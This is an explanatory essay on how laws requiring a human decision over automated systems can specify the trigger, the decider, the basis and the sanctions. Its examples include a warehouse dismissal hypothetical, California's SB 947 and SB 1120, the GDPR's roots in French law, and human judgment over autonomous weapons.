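# Rules that require a human to decide: how regulators can specify where, by whom and on what basis

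## What a rule requiring a human decision must specify

Many laws now require organisations to put a person between an automated system and the people its outputs affect. These laws cover employment, credit, welfare, policing and war, and range from bans on purely automated decisions to general duties of "human oversight". The oldest dates from 1978. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States alone that call for human involvement in algorithmic decisions. Each of these laws and policies creates, or tries to create, a human decision point, which is a place in an automated process where a person must decide before the process may continue or take effect.

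### A warehouse and a one-line law

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company employs 900 people to pick goods in a warehouse. It uses an automated decision system, meaning software that makes decisions about people or produces scores or recommendations for someone else to use. The software logs every scan and works out each worker's speed, error rate and idle time. Every Monday it sends the personnel manager a list of people it recommends dismissing, with a score and a draft letter for each. Parliament then passes a one-line law requiring a human to decide on every dismissal. The company has the manager open the list and click "approve". One Monday she approves forty dismissals in twenty minutes. One of the forty workers is a picker whose speed fell because her supervisor had moved her to the heavy-goods aisle, which the software does not record.

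If a rule requires only that a human decide, nobody can tell whether a company has obeyed it, because the rule doesn't specify what triggers the requirement, who must decide, on what basis, how to prove that someone exercised judgment, or what the penalty is for breaking the rule.

The trigger determines when a human must decide. A rule that covers "dismissal" may not clearly cover a company that stops offering shifts to a worker whose contract guarantees none, or that blocks her login. EU legislators faced this problem with people who find work through apps. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), quoted in the National Law Review, a human being must make any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate" such a worker's contract or account. A legislator might prefer to require human decisions only in hard cases, but that works only if the software can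 identify them. Most systems are poor at detecting cases they can't handle, and Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's digest of official EU guidance, lists reliable handover to humans among the myths.

The decision-maker could be the personnel manager, the shift supervisor, someone at head office or an outside panel. The same directive requires the people who oversee platform software to have "competence, training, and authority", including authority to override the system. Authority is difficult to ensure, because a manager whose bonus depends on clearing the list by noon will rarely refuse a recommendation, even when formally allowed to.

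The rule must also specify the information, reasons and standard on which the decision must rest. A manager who sees only a score can do little except agree with it. With the scan logs, the rota and a statement from the worker, she could find out about the worker's move to the heavy-goods aisle. She also needs to know whether she is deciding if the software applied company policy correctly or if it is fair to dismiss this person, because the same file can support a yes to one question and a no to the other.

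As proof, the company has a record of a click and its time, which looks the same whether the person read carefully or not at all. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, advises them to define and document oversight clearly and to make it more formal as the risk to people rises. The law firm DLA Piper highlights the EDPS checklist's questions about logs, trained users, escalation procedures and operators' authority to disregard an output. The firm thinks the difficult part is turning a legal concept into a process that staff can follow and show they have followed.

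Who gains from enforcement depends on the sanction. If a court can declare the dismissal void, the picker gets her job back, whereas a fine does nothing for her. Personal liability might make the manager careful, or it might only make the manager the person to blame for a list she had no time to check. Crootof and colleagues suggest aiming some penalties at designers who will not say what the human in their system is for. These designers could face fines or a presumption of bad faith in litigation, while those who state the purpose and defend it well could receive lighter scrutiny.

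Crootof and colleagues find that existing law typically fails to identify why a human is involved, what role that person should play, or what skills and support the role requires. Someone else then has to decide these things, and in the warehouse it is whoever designed the approval screen.

### In the loop and on the loop

Lawyers and engineers describe the person's position as "in the loop" or "on the loop." A person in the loop must act before anything takes effect, while a person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. People use these terms loosely, and Crootof and colleagues deliberately use "in the loop" to cover both.

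Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphors of being "in" or "on" the loop with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process can never produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default, but she can intervene to prevent, modify or override it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

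The test separates arrangements that look alike. If the warehouse's dismissal letters go out only after the manager signs them, she is a gate, however routine her signature. If they go out on Wednesday unless she stops them, she is a switch. A well-known scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, as though one were slightly more automatic than the other. Baum and Laux treat the difference as one of kind, and the warehouse example supports them. When the manager is too ill or busy to act, workers keep their jobs if she is a gate but lose them if she is a switch.

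Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of involvement by when someone on the loop acts. In synchronous involvement, the manager might watch the letters queue up and stop one. In asynchronous involvement, she might audit last month's dismissals and have engineers adjust the software, which helps future workers but not those already dismissed. In anticipatory involvement, she might set limits beforehand, such as barring the software from recommending the dismissal of anyone in their first eight weeks, and revise them as results come in. Only synchronous involvement can change an individual decision before it takes effect.

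Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where the process is taken to begin and end. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brake in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The warehouse software might likewise issue written warnings on its own and need a manager's signature only for the dismissal that follows a third warning. The manager is then in the loop for the dismissal but not for the warnings that make it almost certain.

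Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for someone on the loop whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and who can substantially reduce risk by doing so. They concede that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough". On this view, a manager who must approve every letter but reads none is in the loop but does not provide oversight. A trained colleague with a stop button may protect workers better. One person can hold both roles, but she then checks a process she is helping to run. Where a company cannot avoid this, Baum and Laux propose adding an independent reviewer who looks at patterns across many decisions, or having the software show the manager where her judgment differs from a separate benchmark.

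### What the person is there to do

A human's causal position does not establish what purpose the human serves. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human may serve, including some that no legislator would admit to intending. The roles apply to the warehouse as follows.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch factual errors, fit a general result to an individual case, counter bias | Notice the faulty scanner or the move to the heavy-goods aisle |
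| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halt the run when the list jumps from 40 names to 400 |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | Explain the dismissal to the worker |
| Dignitary | Ensure that people do not face judgment by machine alone | Meet the worker and hear her account |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Answer to an employment tribunal |
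| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | Put a name on the form |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Take a day over each case |
| Warm body | Keep a human in a job | Preserve the personnel post |
| Interface | Link the system to the people who deal with it | Enter the worker's replies and deliver the result |

Correction is the role most people have in mind, and Crootof and colleagues illustrate it with Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. An audit later found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. Human review may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a review that leaves 44% of accusations false is a poor safeguard.

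The power and information a person needs depend on why the rule requires a human. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives honest reasons must understand how the system reached its output but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, does not need the ability to alter it. Someone who is there to absorb blame need only be present. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for that person and suspect carmakers of creating some, citing sixteen known cases in which Tesla's software switched itself off less than one second before a crash, leaving the driver formally in control. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, questions more generally whether the mere presence of a human brings accountability or is largely symbolic.

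In the warehouse example, a parliament that wants to catch mistakes like the heavy-goods case should probably name the shift supervisor, who knows about the move, as the decider and include the rota in the basis for the decision. If it is worried about bias, the supervisor may be the wrong choice, because his own shift assignments may be the source. The decider then needs figures for the whole workforce, because a skewed pattern does not show in a single file. If it wants to protect dignity, someone has to meet with the worker, even if the meeting seldom changes the outcome. If it wants someone to answer for the scheme, it should choose a director with the power to shut the scheme down.

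These aims can conflict. Involving a human may be worthwhile for reasons of dignity even if it makes decisions less accurate, though Crootof and colleagues call this trade-off debatable. They are more critical of disguised purposes. Professionals who want to protect their jobs tend to argue that they catch errors, and a legislator who accepts this argument without question may never consider requiring better software instead.

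### Fixing the content in advance or afterwards

Lawyers use "rule" in both a broad and a narrow sense. In the narrow sense, a rule is precise, and the legislator fixes its content when issuing it. A standard is general, and a court or regulator determines its content later, when applying it to something that has already happened. For example, "No dismissal takes effect until a manager has read the worker's full file and written down her reasons" is a rule, while "Dismissals must be subject to meaningful human review" is a standard.

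In his classic paper *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create than standards, because someone has to work out the right content beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each company must guess what "meaningful" will be taken to mean, and each court must work it out again. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can find out cheaply what it demands.

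A rule costs less overall than a standard when *n* × *s* is greater than *D*, where *D* is the extra cost of drafting the rule, *s* is the saving in each case that comes under it, and *n* is the number of cases. If drafting costs an extra 2 million euros and each dismissal then needs 200 euros less of legal work, the rule pays for itself after 10,000 dismissals. Large employers with standard software reach such numbers quickly, which favours rules for routine cases, while a standard suits decisions that are rare and unlike one another.

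That sum does not include mistakes. A rule about dismissals doesn't cover a worker whose shifts are cut to zero, but it does cover one who has already asked to leave. Kaplow discusses this over- and underinclusiveness, and he also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be crude, and the case law under a standard can become very detailed.

A legislator can choose between a rule and a standard separately for each part of a law. In the platform work directive, the trigger for a human decision is close to a rule, because a company can check in advance whether it is about to "restrict, suspend or terminate". The requirement that the decider have "competence, training, and authority" is a standard, and platforms will learn what it means from regulators and courts.

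### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The European Commission warned in 1992 that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility (reprinted in Djeffal, 2020, *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*). The bias can affect people who are trying to do the job well. Baum and Laux describe a slower version, in which a clinician has worked with a warning system for so long that she sees danger in its terms even when she overrides it.

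Rubber-stamping means approving machine outputs without exercising judgment on them. Its causes include automation bias, lack of time, and a well-founded belief that the boss does not want to hear objections. These causes need different remedies. Training may reduce automation bias, for example, but it won't give more time to a reviewer who has only thirty seconds per name. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, argued early on that a decision is still "solely" automated in law if it formally bears a person's name but nobody actively assessed the computer's result.

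### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The provision Bygrave was interpreting has French roots. In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government planned to link its records on citizens through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI, and the scandal led to a data protection law. The government's 1976 draft barred courts and public administrations from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The text of the bill from the Sénat shows that Parliament extended the ban to private decisions and barred courts from using an automated personality profile as a basis at all, even alongside other evidence. Parliament also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used against them in automated processing. According to Djeffal, the legislators had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared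 that people would evade responsibility by relying on computers, though they accepted that human decisions are fallible.

Few countries copied the French until the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 obliged every member state to adopt a version. Its Article 15 gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of matters such as creditworthiness, conduct or "performance at work", which almost exactly describes the warehouse case. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and its Article 22 replaced Article 15 and dropped the list. During the negotiations, the European Parliament had tried to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and to require a human assessment with an explanation. The final compromise kept only "solely". For four decades, drafters argued mainly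 over when the rule should apply and wrote very little about who the human should be or what they should examine. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged Article 22 stronger on its face than its predecessor but doubted that it would change much in practice.

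## Listing the decisions that only a human may make

The most direct way to write a trigger is to name the decision. A legislature can enact that only a person may decide to dismiss a worker or deny an insured patient a treatment. The French law of 1978 did this for court judgments on people's behaviour, and some governments want a treaty that would do it for lethal force. In 2026 California extended the technique to several jobs and services. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), new state laws require public school employees to be people, forbid the California State University to replace its faculty with AI, and require businesses to provide a human customer service representative within fifteen minutes of a request. The California Governor's Office (2026), in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, adds that lawyers may not delegate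 core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI.

### The case for a list

A decision named in a rule is easy to recognise. A personnel manager knows when she is about to dismiss a worker, and the worker knows when he has been dismissed. Kaplow valued the certainty that rules provide cheaply, and that certainty matters most to people who can't afford a lawyer.

Regulators can also apply a list of human-only decisions without estimating risk. If a law instead ties human review to risk, someone must estimate how often a system errs and how much harm the errors do, and the company running the system usually holds the data. A human must make a listed decision whatever the system's error rate, even if a new version of the software makes fewer mistakes.

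The most fundamental argument for a list concerns who chooses which decisions to reserve for humans. Legislators may hold that a person should answer for certain acts even if a machine would perform them more accurately, just as many countries let juries decide guilt without first checking whether they outperform judges. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, made a similar argument when she said that "we cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI". Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (2026) quotes her in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* and reports votes of 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate on the bill she was defending. Voters can look up who made that choice. A risk formula involves similar choices, but they are made by setting thresholds and weights that few voters ever see.

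### What California's SB 947 requires

That bill, SB 947, is the clearest recent example of this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

Under the enacted text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system when it disciplines or dismisses someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not base the decision on output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer concludes is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".

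The reviewer may draw on the data behind the output or on other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, samples of work, peer reviews and witness interviews. An employer that relied primarily on the system must tell the employee so in a separate written notice, state that a human corroborated the output, and give a human contact. The employee may then ask for a description of her data that the system used. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Once someone shows that an employer used a system, the burden of proof moves to the employer. A union contract can waive the Act if the contract has its own protections against algorithmic management. The Act also exempts systems that employers need to comply with certain federal aviation and defence requirements.

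In the warehouse, the manager could no longer approve forty dismissals in twenty minutes unless somebody had corroborated each one. But the Act does not define "solely", "primarily", "corroborate" or "disciplinary". It describes the decider only as "a human" and requires no training, seniority or independence, so the same personnel manager qualifies.

The clauses also differ on what must be corroborated. The reviewer must corroborate "the decision", but the ban on use applies when the employer cannot corroborate "the ADS output". For the picker in the heavy-goods aisle, the scan logs corroborate the output, because she did slow down, but not the decision to dismiss her, because they don't record why she slowed down.

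### From independent investigation to corroboration

This wording came out of two years of bargaining. Senator Jerry McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, passed the legislature in 2025. It would also have required employers to notify workers and job applicants about automated systems, and barred employers from using customer ratings as a system's main input. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported.

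In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), Newsom shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use innocuous tools. He also considered customer ratings a useful way to reward good employees. He wanted to see first how well the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked, since they would help workers understand how automated tools used their data.

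McNerney introduced another bill in 2026 that dropped the advance notices and the provisions on job applicants but was stricter about dismissal. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) analyses the version of 26 March. Under that version, an employer had to act whenever a system "assisted" with a decision, and the human reviewer had to "conduct an independent investigation". The bill also covered independent contractors and "deactivation", or cutting off a worker's access to an app.

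Unions told the committee that 60% of managers use AI for critical decisions about workers and that a fifth of those managers let it decide without any human input. The figures come from a survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé-writing website, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. The unions illustrate the problem better with their account of Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver parcels as contractors. The app marks drivers down for delays even when the cause is a traffic jam or a locked gate. After enough late deliveries, it can dismiss them, often with little chance of appeal.

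Employers, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, replied that the duty would be the same whether a system informed 1% or 99% of a decision. They argued that a full investigation went well beyond what was needed to involve a human before an adverse decision, and that handing over the evidence would expose confidential interviews. Uber and Lyft objected that Proposition 22, a ballot measure on app-based drivers, already governed their appeals. Cities and counties said that nobody had shown them examples of misuse by local government, and that unionised local government staff could already appeal under their contracts.

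Employers won most of these points. By late June the trigger had gone back to "primarily", the clause on customer ratings was gone, and workers had lost the right to sue for themselves. The independent investigation stayed in the bill until 21 August, ten days before the final vote. The marked-up drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that it was replaced by a requirement that a human corroborate the decision, which they may do with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output". The same amendment removed contractors and deactivation from the bill, along with the worker's right to see the corroborating evidence.

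| Version | What triggers human review | What the reviewer must do | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7 (2025, vetoed) | Employer relies primarily on the system | Review other evidence | Workers, plus job applicants for notices |
| SB 947, March 2026 | System assists with the decision | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Employees and contractors |
| SB 947, June 2026 | Employer relies primarily on the output | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Employees and contractors |
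| SB 947, as signed | Employer relies primarily on the output | Corroborate, if need be with the system's own data | Employees |

The August change is probably the most important. A reviewer who must investigate independently has to look beyond the system's record to find out what happened. In the warehouse, she would have to ask the supervisor and learn about the heavy-goods aisle. If she only has to corroborate with the system's own data, she can confirm from the scan logs that the picker was slow without looking further.

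There are arguments for the final wording. Raw data can expose some errors, such as a faulty scanner or one worker's scans recorded under another's name, and fully investigating every written warning would be a heavy load for a small firm. The reviewer must also reject an output she finds misleading, but she will seldom find it misleading if she checks only the data the software used.

The Chamber opposed even the narrowed bill. It predicted that any misstep would lead to costly litigation and that the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias in employment decisions. At the signing, Newsom said that AI should not come "at the expense of workers and families". His earlier objections to notices and customer ratings no longer applied, and the politics had also changed. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had said his treatment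 of nine AI bills would affect their support for any presidential run, and that they won seven of the nine.

### A licence as the answer to who decides

SB 947 lets the employer choose the reviewer. Legislators had a better option in health insurance, where they could require a licensed clinician. US insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary, and software now does much of the sorting. Newsom signed California's SB 1120 in 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. It prohibits a health plan's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may make that determination. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

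SB 1120 therefore specifies who must decide and on what basis, as well as which decisions require a human. Its drafters could be brief because California had reserved such denials to clinicians long before AI became a concern, so they only had to rule out software as a substitute.

Requiring a licence saves a legislature from having to write many of the specifications itself. A licence certifies training and limits the holder to a scope of practice, and an inspector can check it against a public register in a minute. The holder also owes duties to someone other than her employer. A licensing board can end her career if she neglects them, whereas a personnel manager who approves a bad dismissal risks at most her job.

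The federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover roughly half of the people in the public insurance scheme for older Americans, also reserve decisions for people, but more sparingly. A physician or other suitable professional must review the case before a plan refuses a service, wholly or in part, as medically unnecessary. The reviewer needs a current licence and expertise appropriate to the service. Plans need no such review to approve a service, so clinicians spend their time on the decisions that can hurt patients. In February 2024 guidance, the agency that runs Medicare told plans that they may use software to assist their decisions but must base them on the individual patient's circumstances. A program's prediction of how long similar patients usually stay in a nursing facility cannot by itself justify ending a stay.

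Several states passed laws on insurance coverage in 2025, with important differences in wording. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Nebraska forbids insurers' reviewers from basing a denial solely on an algorithm. Texas goes further and bars them from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part.

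In 2026 California extended its requirement for a licensed professional from coverage decisions to treatment. AB 1979 prohibits health care providers from using AI to independently perform clinical functions that state law reserves for licensed professionals, or to advise unlicensed staff on performing them. Clinics and hospitals must also take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers retain independent professional judgment when software informs care, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* (2026).

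Licensed reviewers may still lack the time to decide or the freedom to disagree. Insurers' licensed doctors have reportedly signed refusals within seconds. According to Tobey and colleagues, California's AB 2575 would have protected health workers' choice to override clinical software. It would also have stopped developers and deployers from using that choice as a defence when a patient sued over the software's output. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 947. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that professional judgment therefore stays with clinicians, but without the protection for using it against the algorithm. The vetoed clause on lawsuits targeted what Crootof and colleagues call a liability sponge.

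Reserving decisions for licensed professionals is also hard to extend to other fields. Managers don't need a licence to dismiss people, so a legislature that wants the same benefits in the workplace has to name a post, require training and protect the holder from reprisals. The EU's platform work directive makes a start by requiring reviewers to have competence, training and authority. SB 947 protects employees who complain, but it has no equivalent clause for a reviewer who keeps rejecting the software's recommendations.

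### Restructuring around "solely" and "primarily"

SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on a system, requires a reviewer and a notice when they rely on it primarily, and requires no review when they rely on it less. An employer therefore benefits from reducing its reliance on the system, or from merely documenting that it has.

A click may be enough to avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions, if a court accepts that someone who approves a list has contributed to the decision. Bygrave's reading of the EU rule would prevent this, because a name on a form doesn't count unless the person assessed the result. California's courts have not yet said whether they will read "solely" the same way.

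An employer that wants to avoid relying "primarily" on a system has to design its decision process with some care. Suppose the warehouse replaces its dismissal score with a formula in which the software's score counts for 45%, the supervisor's rating for 30% and attendance for 25%. If "primarily" means more than half, the company no longer relies primarily on the system. If it means more than on any other factor, the company still does. And if the supervisor bases his rating on the software's dashboard, the software's actual weight exceeds 45%, though no document shows it. The notice requirement gives employers a further reason to avoid primary reliance, because an employer that admits it must tell a dismissed worker in writing that a machine's output was the main ground.

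New York City has used a similar threshold since 2023, with discouraging results. Employers must publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, covering a tool only if its score is used alone, outweighs every other criterion or is used to overrule a human conclusion. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the definition.

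Supporters of such laws reply that an employer that really gives weight to the supervisor's view has done much of what the legislators wanted. If the employer only pretends to, SB 947 requires it to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system. Supporters also argue that courts can interpret the wording of such laws by its purpose, as the EU's Court of Justice did in 2023 when it treated a credit agency's score as a decision in its own right because lenders drew strongly on it.

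These replies have force, but they leave courts and inspectors to interpret the law. While the bill still covered contractors, the Labor Commissioner's office expected up to 4,000 complaints a year and estimated that investigating 285 more cases annually would cost about $5.1 million, or roughly $18,000 a case. Because the legislature left "primarily" undefined, what looks like a rule contains a standard, and each application will incur the cost Kaplow described.

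Drafters can also leave out the adverbs. The March version of SB 947 used "assists", which is hard to evade but also covers a supervisor who glances at a dashboard. SB 1120 and the Texas law instead reserve the act itself for a human, so nobody has to measure how far the insurer relied on software. This looks like the better technique wherever the act is formal and someone is qualified to decide. Its one gap is that a clinician who signs the software's draft without reading it has, on paper, made the determination herself.

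### Decisions the list leaves out

Most of the omissions from SB 947 were deliberate. The bill covered contractors and deactivation until August, and the word "deactivation" remains in one enforcement clause, apparently by oversight. Earlier drafts defined employment-related decisions to include pay, schedules, hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, but never required a human to make those decisions. The Act does not help the Flex drivers in the unions' evidence if they are contractors. It also does not help an employee whose shifts the software cuts to zero, unless she can show that the cut was discipline or amounted to dismissal.

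Other gaps arise because technology is hard to describe in advance. The Senate committee's leading example was the case of a Mr Diallo, which the BBC reported in 2018. His manager, who had been laid off, had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. The system then ended the contract and shut off his access to everything. His entry pass stopped working, and guards escorted him from the building. His new manager could do nothing, and the company took three weeks to find the cause.

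The committee's analyst thought Diallo's case was exactly what the bill addressed, but the final Act might not cover it. Diallo may have counted as a contractor. Software that acts on a lapsed date may use none of the techniques in the Act's definition of an automated decision system, which are machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics and AI. The definition also excludes identity and access management tools, which can lock people out.

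Supporters answer that a legislature can add to a list. California did so on the day Newsom signed SB 947. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that because her voice is hoarse, she struggles with software that scores her empathy. A low score is not in itself discipline, so SB 947 may never apply to it. But the same day, Newsom also signed AB 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Cities and counties may also go further than SB 947, because the Act leaves stricter local ordinances in force.

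Adding decisions to a list is slow, though. McNerney took two sessions, and had a bill vetoed, before securing human review of two kinds of decision, while a company can reconfigure its software in an afternoon. A broader trigger, such as the GDPR's reference to decisions with significant effects, covers cases that nobody foresaw, but a company can't always tell beforehand whether it applies. Supporters of lists accept the gaps because a list makes clear what is covered. A courier who works as a contractor can read SB 947 and see that it doesn't cover him, and his union then knows which words to ask for in the next bill.

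## Human judgment over the use of force

Governments have spent longer trying to specify human decisions about the use of weapons than about anything else. The French law of 1978 is older, but the drafters who copied it wrote little about the person who decides. The debate over weapons has been about that person from the start. The US Department of Defense adopted a policy in 2012. States began expert talks in Geneva in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the talks continue.

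The question of human judgment arose early for weapons, partly because they could select targets long before software could dismiss employees. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s. The law of war also assumes that a human decides. Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Drafters of weapons rules therefore already had a list of judgments that a person must make, but they disagree about how long before the explosion that person may make them.

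### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Both versions require weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't oblige anyone to approve a particular strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

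The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person monitors it and can intervene.

There is no agreed definition of "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on a weapon's operating environment. A gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship has seconds to act, and the sea around it may be empty. In Kaplow's terms the phrase is a standard, but the courts that would normally work out what a standard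 requires seldom review military strikes.

Most of the content has come from procedure instead. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added a full-page flowchart of the decisions officials must work through, and a working group to oversee the process. Experts told the magazine that the revision had turned an "amorphous" review into a procedure people could follow, though it placed no major new limits on the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon can waive the review and that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has taken an active part in drone strikes.

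The Pentagon's directive names, by office, the officials who decide whether to develop and field a weapon, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and sets out what they must check. For decisions to attack, it refers only to commanders and operators.

This may change. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period had ended by the autumn, apparently without a new published text. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice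 of targets. Those records would help an investigator more than the word "appropriate", because she could compare them with what the operator saw on the screen.

### Meaningful human control

Critics of the US formula wanted a minimum level of human control. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaigning organisation, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. An "appropriate" level of judgment might be none at the moment of firing, which would be hard to call meaningful control. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, ties the phrase to responsibility. On this view, a commander can't properly answer for a weapon she doesn't control, and control requires a functional understanding of the system. That gives drafters some guidance on the basis for the decision. Just Security nevertheless finds "meaningful human control"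 as ambiguous as the Pentagon's phrase. It is unclear, for example, whether launching forty drones is one attack or forty.

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from December of that year, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to secure it. A human should assess the legal obligations. Those responsible should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, and it should allow timely deactivation or be able to disable itself.

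The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wanted to keep this detail. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it also complained that the next summer's draft no longer restricted targets to things that are always military, such as tanks and warships, and did not ban weapons that target people.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. In a transcript of the following week's talks, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, describes a requirement of human judgment and control and a specification of how people exercise it. Austria's delegate regretted that a few states had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.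 Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also thought the text understated the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Five stages of an attack

Just Security describes a case that shows where each formula places the human. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover.

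None of the formulas specifies the decider's rank, so the table's second column is based on ordinary military practice and Article 57. The last column uses a strict reading of "individual attacks", meaning each strike.

| Stage | Who decides, and what that person must know | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft, December 2025 | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the mission | The brigade commander: what the drones can recognise and where civilians are | Drones must keep to the time and area she intends | She should limit targets, area, duration and number of engagements | She must also understand how the drones function |
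| Selecting the target | A targeting officer: that these vehicles are enemy tanks | An operator selects, unless the weapon is autonomous | Software may select within the limits | A person must judge each target |
| Approving the attack | The commander, with a lawyer: expected civilian harm and military gain | No separate approval | A human assesses the law, at no stated moment | A person must approve each strike |
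| Releasing the weapon | The drone operator: that nothing has changed since approval | A person activates the weapon, perhaps before it has a target | Same | A person must release it at a known target |
| Aborting | The operator: what the drones are about to hit | An operator can stop a supervised weapon | Timely deactivation or self-destruction | A person must be able to step in |

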